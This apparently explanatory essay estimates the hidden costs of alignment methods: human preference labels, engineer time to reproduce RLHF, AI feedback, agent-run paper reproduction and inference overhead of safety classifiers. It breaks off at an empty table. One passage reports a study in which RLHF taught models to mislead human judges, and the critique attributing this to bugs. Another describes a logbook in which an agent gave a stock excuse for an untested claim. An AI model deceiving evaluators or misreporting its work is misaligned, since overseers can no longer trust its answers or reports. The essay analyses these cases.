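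According to Lambert, discarded data adds to the cost. A typical contract with a labelling company runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer should expect to throw out more of the early batches, which help the two sides agree on what they want. Even a smaller contract of this kind costs about $500,000. Teams also drop labels on purpose. The InstructGPT team left out ties when training its reward model, and *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' documentation, notes that Anthropic left out comparisons in which the labeller had only the weakest preference.

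*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, shows the need for repeat collection most clearly. Meta gathered comparisons weekly and trained five successive versions of its chat model with RLHF. As the model improved, its answers changed, and a reward model that had seen only the old answers could quickly lose accuracy. The team therefore considered it important to collect new comparisons from the latest version before each round of tuning. For Llama 3, Meta updated the pool of models used for its image-and-text comparisons every week, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

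Example answers written by people stay useful longer. The model learns to imitate them directly, so it matters less which model was current when they were written.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants 10,000 usable comparisons that reflect its own rules about harmful answers. It has three people judge each one, discards a quarter of the data, and repeats the whole collection once when it moves to a new model. It also trains 40 annotators for ten hours each, at $20 an hour. The prices per judgment in the table come from Lambert, and the other figures are assumptions that readers can replace.

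| Running total | Judgments | At $1 each | At $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comparisons, one judgment each | 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Three judgments each | 30,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| A quarter of the data discarded | 40,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Second collection for a new model | 80,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Annotator training | 80,000 | $88,000 | $808,000 |

A paper might describe all this as "10,000 comparisons". A reader who assumed a dollar per comparison would estimate $10,000, which is too low by a factor of almost nine. With a single judgment per item, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, the low estimate falls to about $35,000, still more than three times the reader's figure.

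Using a quoted price in the formula can also count a cost twice, so the user has to check what the price covers. A labelling company's price may already include training, quality checks and more than one judgment per item, in which case $F$ should contain only the buyer's own time and $k$ should be one.

### How the bill disappears from papers

The simplest way to avoid paying for labels is to use a public dataset, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended when they introduced DPO. Even Meta did this in part for Llama 2's reward models. It lists 2,919,326 comparisons, of which 1,418,091 were its own and the rest, slightly more than half, came from public sources. The public comparisons included about 166,000 from Anthropic and more than a million from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers.

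Meta mixed public comparisons with its own, saw no harm, and kept them. But public labels compare answers from other models, and Lambert cites research that found comparisons of answers from closely related models particularly important for RLHF. A paper that tests a method on public data has no label cost, so anyone who needs new labels to use the method cannot infer their cost from the paper.

Researchers can also simulate the people who give judgments. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, reviewed how researchers collect feedback and found that many recent advances had been tested only with synthetic judgments, because studies with real people are difficult and expensive. In a video game, for example, a program can choose whichever of two attempts scored more points. It answers immediately and consistently,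 however many comparisons it makes. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues consider simulated judgments useful for comparing algorithms, but not sufficient by themselves.

Such papers measure efficiency by the number of labels a method needs, which makes cost hard to estimate because people take anywhere from seconds to minutes to answer, depending partly on the question. Suppose one method needs 1,000 labels at 10 seconds each and another needs 600 harder ones at 30 seconds each. The second needs 40 percent fewer labels but takes five hours of work instead of 2.8. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend measuring labelling time for this reason. They also observed that many papers do not report who gave the feedback, although an expert and a crowdworker differ in both price and reliability. Their review is qualitative, so it does not measure what share of papers simulate feedback or leave out the source.

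Other papers use real people and report how many labels they gave, but not the price or the hours. What counts as one label can be as unclear as the price. Contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the same work could be counted as 33,000 rankings or as between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before accounting for ties. At $1 per ranking, the total would be $33,000, but at $1 per pair it could be more than $1 million. The contractors also scored each answer from one to seven and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, and neither count includes this work.

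### Published counts and estimated spending

The best-documented projects are several years old. Chalkidis examined the documentation for six series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and graded it on ten questions, including how much preference data the developer collected and who the annotators were. Only the documentation for the GPT, Claude and Llama series ever included detailed answers, nearly all from 2022 and 2023. Later documents contain much less of this information or none.

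Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides secrecy, such as a shift of interest toward reasoning and other new abilities, and growing use of labels from AI models. The survey also describes growth from 50,000–200,000 pairs in early projects to millions later. The evidence for "millions" is thin, consisting of Llama 2, with 1.4 million pairs, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for which the survey's detailed entry gives no figure.

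The table below separates what developers published from what outsiders can estimate. The first three estimates multiply the published count by Lambert's prices of $1 and $10. They are rough costs of buying the judgments in 2026, excluding discarded data and preparation. The last estimate comes from *frontier model post training*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

| Project | Published by the developer | Outside estimate |
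|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers | $33,000 to $330,000 |
| Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data | About 160,000 comparisons, released to the public | $160,000 to $1.6 million |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 written examples | $1.4 million to $14 million, comparisons only |
| Llama 3.1 | No total | $10 million to $20 million or more |

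The estimate for Llama 3.1 is based on the Llama 2 counts and on rumors, and it covers only the final model. It is useful as an order of magnitude. None of the four developers' accounts includes a price that could confirm or refute these sums.

A second calculation, based on hours, can test the first. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers of about 230 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded how strongly they preferred one. If each comparison took five minutes, the 1.4 million comparisons required about 118,000 hours. At $15 an hour, wages would be $1.8 million, near the bottom of the range in the table. The labelling company's margin and the longer conversations in the data would raise this figure, so a total of several million dollars seems plausible. A total of $14 million would require much slower work or much higher pay.

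Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent releases of human preference data. But as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both all their human preference data and their collection methods. One obstacle is that the standard terms of labelling contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the results.

### Paying the authors of the training text

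Writing the text that language models learn from in pretraining is also human work, but it goes unpaid. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to hire people to write that text. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words would cost about $2.14, and a trillion about $2.1 billion.

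At these rates, the text for each of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. For GPT-4, it would have cost 300 times as much.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low rates. Thirty words a minute is slow for typing but leaves no time for thinking or research. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

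Kandpal and Raffel also discuss objections to the idea that developers owe this money. A programmer who learns something from a blog post and earns a promotion does not owe the blogger a share, and one can argue that a model also turns its training text into something new. When they wrote, courts in the United States had not settled whether fair use under copyright law protects such training. Mandatory payment might also leave only the richest companies able to train large models. For three of the ten companies they examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

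Another problem with treating the result as a missing expense is that the cost of replacing a text is not the price its author would accept for a license. People wrote most of the web for their own reasons, and a developer who had to commission every word would use far fewer words. The estimate is a persuasive measure of how much human effort the models depend on, but a much less persuasive forecast of what developers would pay.

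It also concerns pretraining, so it does not belong in the budget of a company that applies an alignment method to an existing model. The nearest equivalent in preference data is the million StackExchange comparisons in Meta's list, which come from volunteers' votes. At $1 per comparison, they would have cost about as much as two of the smaller labelling contracts that Lambert describes.

### Has AI feedback removed the cost?

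Many teams now ask a language model which of two answers is better. Lambert estimates that each such label costs less than one cent with a model such as GPT-4o. At that price, the first 10,000 judgments in the worked example would cost under $100, instead of $10,000 or more from people.

Much research can avoid the cost of human judgments by using AI feedback instead. Academic studies have found that models trained on AI preferences perform about as well as models trained on human ones, especially on chat tasks. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, and many new teams never buy human data.

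Replacing human judges with a model may save proportionally less on a whole project than on each label, because somebody still has to choose prompts, generate answers and filter the results. Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, estimated that a method in which a model judges its own answers was 11 times cheaper than Llama 2's collection of human judgments. This is one outsider's estimate and deserves little weight.

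A team also has to check the quality of the model's judgments. *TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data automatically, reports such a check on 300 randomly chosen items. Human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80 percent of the time. Humans and models agreed about as often, with some pairs reaching 90 percent, while the models consistently agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time. If three people judged all 300 items at $1 to $10 per judgment, the check would cost $900 to $9,000. That could be many times the price of the AI labels, though still a modest sum.

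A small random check works well for typical requests but poorly for rare ones. If one prompt in a hundred concerns weapons, a sample of 300 will contain about three such prompts, too few to measure the model's accuracy on them. A team working on a safety method would have to pick these cases deliberately and perhaps pay experts to judge them.

High agreement among models is not strong evidence of accuracy either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Having more people judge each item reduces the noise in human labels, but adding more models doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. Studies have also found that models prefer their own answers to those of other models.

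One compromise is to pay people only for the difficult items. *RLTHF* (2025) first has a language model label everything. It then trains a reward model on those labels, uses the reward model's scores to find items the language model probably got wrong, and has people correct them. It repeats the process as the labels improve. If people had to relabel a tenth of 10,000 items, their work would cost $1,000 to $10,000. That would be more than nine-tenths of the labelling bill, since the AI labels would cost less than $100.

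The most advanced developers seem to have kept paying for human judgments. According to Chalkidis, Meta acknowledged that models had generated most of the training data for Llama 3, yet Interconnects estimated that the preference data for Llama 3.1 cost $10 million to $20 million. Lambert reports that leading companies still regard such data as a competitive advantage, though nobody has publicly tested whether it gives them finer control over their products. People also write the principles that AI judges apply and supply the correct answers for many of the tests. In the most recent documents that Chalkidis examined, OpenAI and Anthropic do not say how they use human-collected data, or whether they still use any.

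### Estimating a bill that a paper leaves out

To estimate what a method's labels cost, a reader should first find out whether one label was a choice between two answers, a ranking of several, or a written reply. Multiplying the number of labels by a current price per label gives one estimate. Multiplying the number of labels by a guess at the time each took and by an hourly wage gives another. If the two differ by much more than a factor of ten, the reader has probably misunderstood what one label was. The reader then has to decide which labels an adopter would need to buy again.

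Evaluation labels are the easiest to forget. Human judges gave about 7,000 verdicts in the tests of CS-RLHF. At $1 to $10 each, these would cost $7,000 to $70,000 on the open market, or 15 to 150 times the $470 of computing that the paper's GPU-hours imply. An adopter would need 2,344 verdicts just to compare the new model with the current one on the same 1,172 prompts and the same two questions. These verdicts should come from people who did not label the training data. Otherwise, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns, a good result may show only that the model has learned its labellers' habits. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labellers for evaluation.

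Readers would have to guess much less about the cost of human judgments if authors reported how many they collected, how many they kept and how many hours the work took. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used labelers paid by the hour, and a team that pays this way should be able to get the hours from its payroll.

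## How much engineer time does it take to make a published method work?

Engineer time is the hardest of these costs to estimate. None of the three conference checklists includes a question about it, and research groups have little reason to record their hours. Most of the evidence comes from people who tried to make someone else's method work and wrote down what happened.

Matthew Rahtz reproduced an early form of RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published in 2017, describes how to train a game-playing program without giving it the game's score. People choose the better of two short video clips of its play, and a network called the reward predictor serves as the reward model.

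Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding this system as a side project. Rahtz planned for three months, meant as a pessimistic estimate, and took about eight. Other commitments caused some of the delay, but the work also took more hours than expected. Getting the code to work in even a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

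| Where the project ran | Computing used | Cost to Rahtz |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 GPU-hours and 7,700 CPU core-hours | $650 |
| FloydHub, a cloud service for machine learning | 292 GPU-hours | $200 |
| University cluster | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 CPU cores | None |

Rahtz was horrified by the $850 total, but the labour was almost certainly worth far more. At $50 an hour, $850 pays for 17 hours of work. Even one hour a day for eight months comes to about 240 hours, worth $12,000.

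### Where the months went

One fault held Rahtz up for a couple of months. The system feeds game images into two training loops, one for the program that plays and one for the reward predictor. Images normally need rescaling to a standard range first, and Rahtz had forgotten to do this for the predictor. The rewards also had a scaling problem. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so Rahtz had no sign of either mistake.

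Training went much better when Rahtz gave the network the difference between successive images instead of the images themselves. Subtracting one image from the next removes the background, but this helped more than it should have, and Rahtz found the missing rescaling by working out why.

Another mistake in Rahtz's version helped it work. The predictor used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The predictor compares two clips by running both through the same network, so dropout should have switched off the same parts for both, but it didn't. Correcting this stopped the whole system from learning, although the predictor was as accurate as before. An engineer who follows a paper faithfully can therefore get a worse result than one who makes a lucky error.

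Slow training runs increased the engineer time needed. Training a program to win at the video game Pong took up to ten hours, so an engineer who tested one guess each night could spend a week on ideas that half an hour's thought would have ruled out. Rahtz became more productive by running fewer experiments and sometimes thinking for several days before starting one. A company with spare GPUs can partly substitute computing for engineer time by testing many guesses at once, but Rahtz warns that trying things too quickly can keep people from noticing what evidence they need. Unstable training also added to engineer time, since settings that had once worked succeeded in only one of three reruns.

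Eight months is probably too high an estimate for an engineer today who works full-time, has better tools and starts from released code. But Rahtz only had to make the method work on simple games, while an adopter also has to fit it into an existing training system and make it work on the company's own data.

### Three details that can spoil RLHF

RLHF for language models has similar pitfalls. Hugging Face engineers rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code and matched its learning curves, the graphs of how scores change during training. They published a long list of details they had to get right to do this.

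The first concerns the scale of the reward. OpenAI's code rescales the reward model's scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$r'(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores for answers from the original language model. The code rescales the scores both before and after training the reward model. This step matters because RLHF weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 5 and an engineer skips the rescaling, the reward counts five times as much as intended, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five. The engineer could copy $\beta$ exactly from the paper and still get a model that drifts much too far.

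Another problem comes from padding, the filler that software adds to shorter prompts so that all the prompts it processes together have the same length. The model has to ignore the filler and number the real words as if it weren't there. With Hugging Face's own software library, the engineers had to supply these position numbers when calculating probabilities. When they also supplied them while the model was writing answers, the text degenerated, because the library was already making the adjustment.

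The third detail is a single division in OpenAI's code. When the code calculates how probable an answer was, it divides the network's outputs by the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. When the engineers left this step out in an informal test, the model drifted from its starting point faster than expected and performed worse.

Papers can also contain plain errors. The engineers noticed that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* leaves a square root out of the formula for the reward model's random starting weights, although OpenAI's code includes it. For a network 1,280 units wide, following the printed formula would make the starting weights about 36 times too small.

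These mistakes can all occur without producing an error message. Hugging Face could catch them because it had the original code and could compare numbers at each step. An engineer who has only the paper sees a disappointing final score and cannot tell whether the method or the implementation caused it.

Adopters of well-known methods can avoid much of this work by using a maintained library, as the Hugging Face engineers advise for advanced users. Libraries can still have bugs, such as the seed bug Li found in widely shared training software, and a method published last month may exist only as its inventors' code. Rahtz recommends choosing papers whose methods have few components. By that standard, DPO has an advantage that GPU-hour comparisons leave out, because it has no separate reward model whose scores could be on the wrong scale.

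### When the original result is in doubt

Engineers can also lose months on a method that works no better than the one it was meant to replace. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p sampling, a way of choosing each word a language model writes. The min-p paper had been one of the highest-rated submissions to the ICLR conference in 2025. The labmate found that almost any sampling method could look like the best available if comparisons did not control for tuning. Three months of full-time work is about 480 hours, or $24,000 at $50 an hour, and an engineer at a company would cost more.

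A dispute over an alignment paper shows how hard it can be to check whether a result holds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from ICLR 2025, reported that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to persuade people that its answers are right without improving the answers. Its tests included questions about long stories and programming problems. The finding attracted attention because the researchers presented the behavior as an unintended result of standard practice.

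Another group planned to extend the work and began by rerunning the released code on the story questions. They reproduced the published pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models chose one option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even the original team's starting model chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

A likely explanation was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than an eighth of the model's input limit. For most questions, the input therefore left out the passage with the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Without the passage, a model can only guess, and it earns more reward if the guess sounds convincing.

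The group then switched to a model that could read more text, gave the whole story to both networks, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. They concluded that the published effect came largely from bugs that a company would have fixed.

The original team disagreed, pointing out that cutting long inputs is common in popular RLHF software and that many companies cannot afford to train on very long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate human judges who lack the time to check a long source. They stood by their claim but accepted that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins.

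The critics have the better case on disclosure, because the paper did not mention either restriction and readers who took the setup for standard practice could not have known about them. Their explanation of the cause is weaker. When they put the restrictions back into their new setup, accuracy dropped sharply, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so changing the model or having it reason first must have been enough to remove the effect. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, and they ran only small checks on the programming test. Their results show that the finding is fragile but don't settle how often normal RLHF produces misleading models.

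Checking even this much was expensive for an academic group. Each corrected run needed about eight A100 chips for three days, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at $2 per GPU-hour. The critics could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the chips. More than half a year passed between their first message to the original team and publication. During those months, a company that had started building a product on the paper would have spent its own engineers' time.

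### How complete is the code that authors release?

The critics could find the shortened stories only because the original team had released its code. But the release was incomplete, so the critics had to rewrite the supervised training code for the programming test from a general description.

Gaps between a paper and its code are common. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, an AI agent that compares a paper with its code, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025 (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Code was available for 87 of them. There were only 8 papers for which the agent found code that produced every result it tried to trace.

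The agent listed 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Most involved missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial, so the list is fairly reliable.

Based on these numbers, an adopter should probably expect to fill gaps even when a paper links to its code. The numbers can't be converted directly into hours, because a missing plotting script takes no time from an adopter, while a loss function that differs from the one in the paper might take weeks to discover. The sample also covers all of machine learning, not just alignment methods.

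Engineers who get stuck often post a question on GitHub, the site where most teams publish their code. ReproRepo used such posts to test whether agents could spot the obstacles in advance. According to oracore.dev, a technology site, the best agent found at least one problem similar to a user's complaint for about 90 percent of the papers. That could save an engineer time at the start of a project, but a paper may have several obstacles, and the engineer still has to remove each one.

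### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face organized a much larger test of what agents can do. For 19 days, participants used coding agents to try to reproduce papers accepted to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and published a logbook of each attempt. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 2,226 papers. By comparison, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an established event for reproduction studies and now a NeurIPS track, accepted 16 papers this year.

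| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The rows overlap because a paper can have one claim verified and another falsified. The 12 percent is not the share of ICML papers that are correct, and the other 88 percent didn't necessarily fail. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive results to missing files and tests that were too small.

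An automated judge read each logbook and gave a verdict on every major claim in the paper. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a "toy" reproduction (at reduced scale or scope) earned one, and anything else earned none. If a paper relied on a commercial model that was not the subject of the research, participants could substitute an open model of a similar class and still get full credit.

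The judge was the same model, GLM-5.2, for every judgment. It assessed the evidence in the logbook and did not run experiments itself. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the participant who came second, counted the results again from the public records and found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

One of these claims was a mathematical result supposed to hold up to and including a certain limit. ProCreations tested it at the limit and found that it failed. Another participant tested smaller values, saw a discrepancy near the limit and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks. ProCreations ran the better experiment, but someone who saw only the other verdict would have thought the claim held.

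The recount also indicates how little human time some attempts took. The two leading participants filed 363 and 352 logbooks, together more than a tenth of the total. Someone working ten hours a day throughout the event would have had about half an hour for each. That is far less than Rahtz's eight months, although most of these papers were probably easier to test, and participants could pick the ones they liked.

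Computing power was much scarcer than agents' labour. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the first 750 participants to apply could each get $20 in GPU credit. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that pays for ten hours, or about 4 percent of one training cycle of CS-RLHF. Participants could spend their own money, but those who relied on the credit had to shrink most experiments that trained a language model. Methods like RLHF were therefore among the hardest to reproduce fully, however good the agent was.

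In one logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participating agent tried to test a method for faster text generation using only Anthropic's commercial interface, which does not let users train the model. The logbook marks a claim about scheduling as inconclusive because testing it would require reinforcement learning. But as the logbook states it, the claim concerns scheduling by dynamic programming, an ordinary optimization technique. The agent seems to have given a stock excuse for not testing a claim it had not understood, which is a reason to read the inconclusive verdicts with some care.

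In Hugging Face's instructions for agents, the organizers asked them to attempt an independent reproduction even if a paper had no code, data or trained model. They also required every logbook to open with a table comparing the hardware, computing time and cost of the attempt with those of a full replication. If the agents filled in these tables properly, the logbooks contain thousands of estimates of what it costs to rerun a published experiment, a figure that authors seldom report.

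The event uncovered real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that did not match the one in the theory, and an evaluation that padding had distorted. The last two are the kind of easily missed fault that Rahtz and the Hugging Face engineers spent so much effort on. Some authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers. But reviewers also overturned some of the agents' claims to have falsified results, so people still had to examine the results that mattered.

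### Are agents making this cost small?

Agents have improved quickly at this work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set a demanding standard by asking agents to replicate 20 prominent ICML papers from scratch. The agents had to understand each paper, write all the code and run the experiments. *PaperBench* graded them on a long list of smaller steps.

A year later, researchers were training agents specifically for replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) presents Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters that uses other coding agents as tools. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both far more general models, on replication tasks that were not in its training. Many companies can afford to run a model of that size themselves.

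Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent turn each claim in a paper into a target and record evidence for it. In twelve runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets. But the agent chose the targets itself and divided the same paper differently between runs, and its numbers varied in how closely they matched the paper's. A perfect score on such a test is good evidence that agents can complete a replication, but weaker evidence that two attempts would give an adopter the same answer.

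OpenAI tracks how its own researchers use agents, and its figures are the most relevant ones for a company. Udinmwen (2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

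A success rate does not directly give the time saved, because somebody has to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes an engineer $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and checking takes $c$ hours. If the engineer redoes every failed task by hand, the expected time per task is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

and the agent saves time only if $c$ is less than $pT$. The table below uses OpenAI's success rates for a task of three hours, with half an hour for checking.

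| Kind of task | Agent's success rate | Engineer's time with an agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.13 hours | 62% |
| All research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 2.12 hours | 29% |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |

The savings could be larger in practice, because a failed attempt often contains useful code and an engineer can ask the agent to try again. But if checking took an hour and a half instead of half an hour, the agent would slightly increase the engineer's work on the average task.

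Checking an agent's work on alignment methods can take an engineer a long time. An engineer can quickly see whether an agent has noticed a crashed run. It is much harder to see that an agent left reward rescaling out of its RLHF implementation, because the program runs and the model still improves a little. Half an hour would not have been enough to find Rahtz's missing normalization. Agents can also help with checking, as AuditOwl does, and this may save more time than having them write the code.

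Longer tasks still need people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, a human had to intervene at least once. Making a new method work usually takes many such tasks in sequence, and an unnoticed mistake in one affects all the later ones.

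Coding agents also cost money to run. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers used as much as $23,000 a day in computing for them. At $100 an hour, an engineer costs $800 for an eight-hour day, about 3.5 percent of that amount. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, and its researchers use them for far more than reproducing papers. An outside company working this way would have to pay list price or use cheaper models. Even at a tenth of the daily amount, a month of 21 working days would cost about $48,000 per researcher, so the company might finish sooner but not spend less.

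Prices are falling fast enough that this comparison may soon change. The time needed to check an agent's work will depend more on what authors publish. If a team released its learning curves, along with the average reward and the drift from the original model at regular steps, an agent could compare its own run with theirs and stop at the first large difference. Hugging Face's engineers worked this way, and most teams already log these numbers.

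## What does a method add to the cost of every answer?

A company pays its engineers once to get a method working, but it pays for inference overhead on every answer. Methods that only change a model's weights, such as RLHF and DPO, add no overhead unless the trained model writes longer answers, while methods that do extra work during answering always add some. On a serving bill of $100,000 a month, a 1 percent overhead costs $1,000 a month, about twice the $470 of computing in a CS-RLHF training cycle.

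### Measures of overhead

A language model processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but they are mostly idle during generation because fetching the model's weights from memory for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. A method can add work to either phase, so engineers need several measures. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) define the table's three speed measures in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*.

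| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extra computing | Added operations or GPU time per request |
| Time to first token | Wait between sending a request and the first token of the answer |
| Time per output token | Average gap between tokens after that |
| Capacity | Requests per second that a system can handle within set limits on delay |
| Memory | Space for extra models and for the intermediate results of answers in progress |
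| Extra tokens | Text that a model reads or writes beyond the prompt and the answer |

A single percentage can give an incomplete picture of the time a method adds, because the figure depends on which delay is measured and how long the prompt is. *ADTGuard* (2026) presents a safeguard that checks an answer while the model writes it. With a 128-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the safeguard raised the total time by 12.7 percent, from 18.9 to 21.4 seconds, and the time to the first token by 87 percent, from 25 to 46 milliseconds. The larger percentage is harmless because nobody notices 22 milliseconds, but some users would notice an extra 2.4 seconds. With a 2,048-token prompt, a similar added delay raised the time to the first token by only 13 percent.

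An average delay also doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are. A prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median delay of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent of requests took 326 milliseconds or more. If these slow requests occurred independently, an agent that made 50 filtered requests would have about a 40 percent chance of encountering at least one.

### Counting the extra work

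The easiest method to count is best-of-n sampling, in which only the highest-scoring of $n$ answers goes to the user, as in CS-RLHF's ten-answer safeguard. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to align a model at the time of answering. If writing an answer costs $c$ and scoring it costs $s$, the total is

$$n(c+s)$$

CS-RLHF generates ten answers to each question and scores each answer with two scorers, for twenty scorings in total. If a scoring takes a tenth as much compute as a generation, the question takes twelve times as much compute as usual. The increase is smaller for long prompts, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result. If processing the prompt accounts for half the compute of an ordinary answer, generating ten answers takes 5.5 times as much compute as generating one, not counting the scoring.

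Other methods use a second model to guide the choice of each token, and the compute they add depends on how often that model runs. ARGS has a reward model score each of the main model's most likely next tokens. With ten candidates and a reward model that takes $g$ times as much compute to run as the main model, each token takes $1+10g$ times the compute of the main model alone. GenARM trains a reward model to predict scores for possible next tokens directly, which reduces this to about $1+g$. If the two models are the same size, ARGS takes 11 times the usual compute and GenARM about twice.

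Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compare safety classifiers whose cost ranges from 0.6 to 25 percent of the cost of the model they guard. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed, so they put its cost at about 0.1 percent, an illustrative figure because the real one depends on confidential details. They also give a formula for screening in two stages, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes a fraction $f$ of the traffic to an expensive one:

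$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

The delay a classifier adds depends on its design. A small classifier can read the prompt while the main model reads it, so it doesn't have to delay the first token. A separate classifier that checks the answer always runs at least one step behind the model that writes it.

A guardrail can also create work for the model it guards. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes one that reviews an agent's plan at each step and can send it back to the agent for revision. The average step took 6.98 seconds with the guardrail and 1.88 without it. At those averages, a 20-step task would take about 140 seconds instead of 38.

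A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer generates three times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone. At 20 milliseconds per token, the user waits an extra 20 seconds for the answer to begin. The usual time-to-first-token metric excludes this wait, because the first token is part of the reasoning. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore also measures the time to the first token the user can see.

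Classifiers that reason are much slower than those that only output a label. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), delays ranged from 0.04 seconds for a small classifier to 8.6 seconds for large models that reasoned about each request. In *RealGuard* (2026), models took 29 to 68 milliseconds to give only a label, and writing out the reasoning for an auditor added 218 to 245 milliseconds. The added time is harder to measure when the main model does the safety reasoning itself, because the same reasoning may also help it solve the user's problem.

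### How batching changes the overhead

Researchers often time requests one at a time. Production systems use batching, fetching the weights once to write the next token of many answers. On a lightly loaded chip, the extra answers add very little time. *SimpleTool* (2026) found that writing eight sequences together took only 8.2 percent longer per token than writing one. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that on vLLM, a widely used serving engine, writing 128 answers to a single request took two to three times as long as writing one. A user of best-of-128 might therefore wait two or three times as long while the model writes 128 times as much text.

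A chip's spare arithmetic capacity runs out when the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights from memory. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) estimates this point from the ratio of the chip's peak arithmetic speed to its peak memory speed. On a busy server, other people's requests may already have used up the spare capacity.

Suppose a model takes 0.1 seconds to read a prompt and 10 seconds to generate an answer, and that the GPU can generate up to 50 answers at once without slowing down. A safety classifier takes 0.05 seconds to read a request. The table shows the GPU time for each request, excluding best-of-ten's scoring step.

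| Setting | Ordinary answer | Best of ten | Ordinary answer plus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
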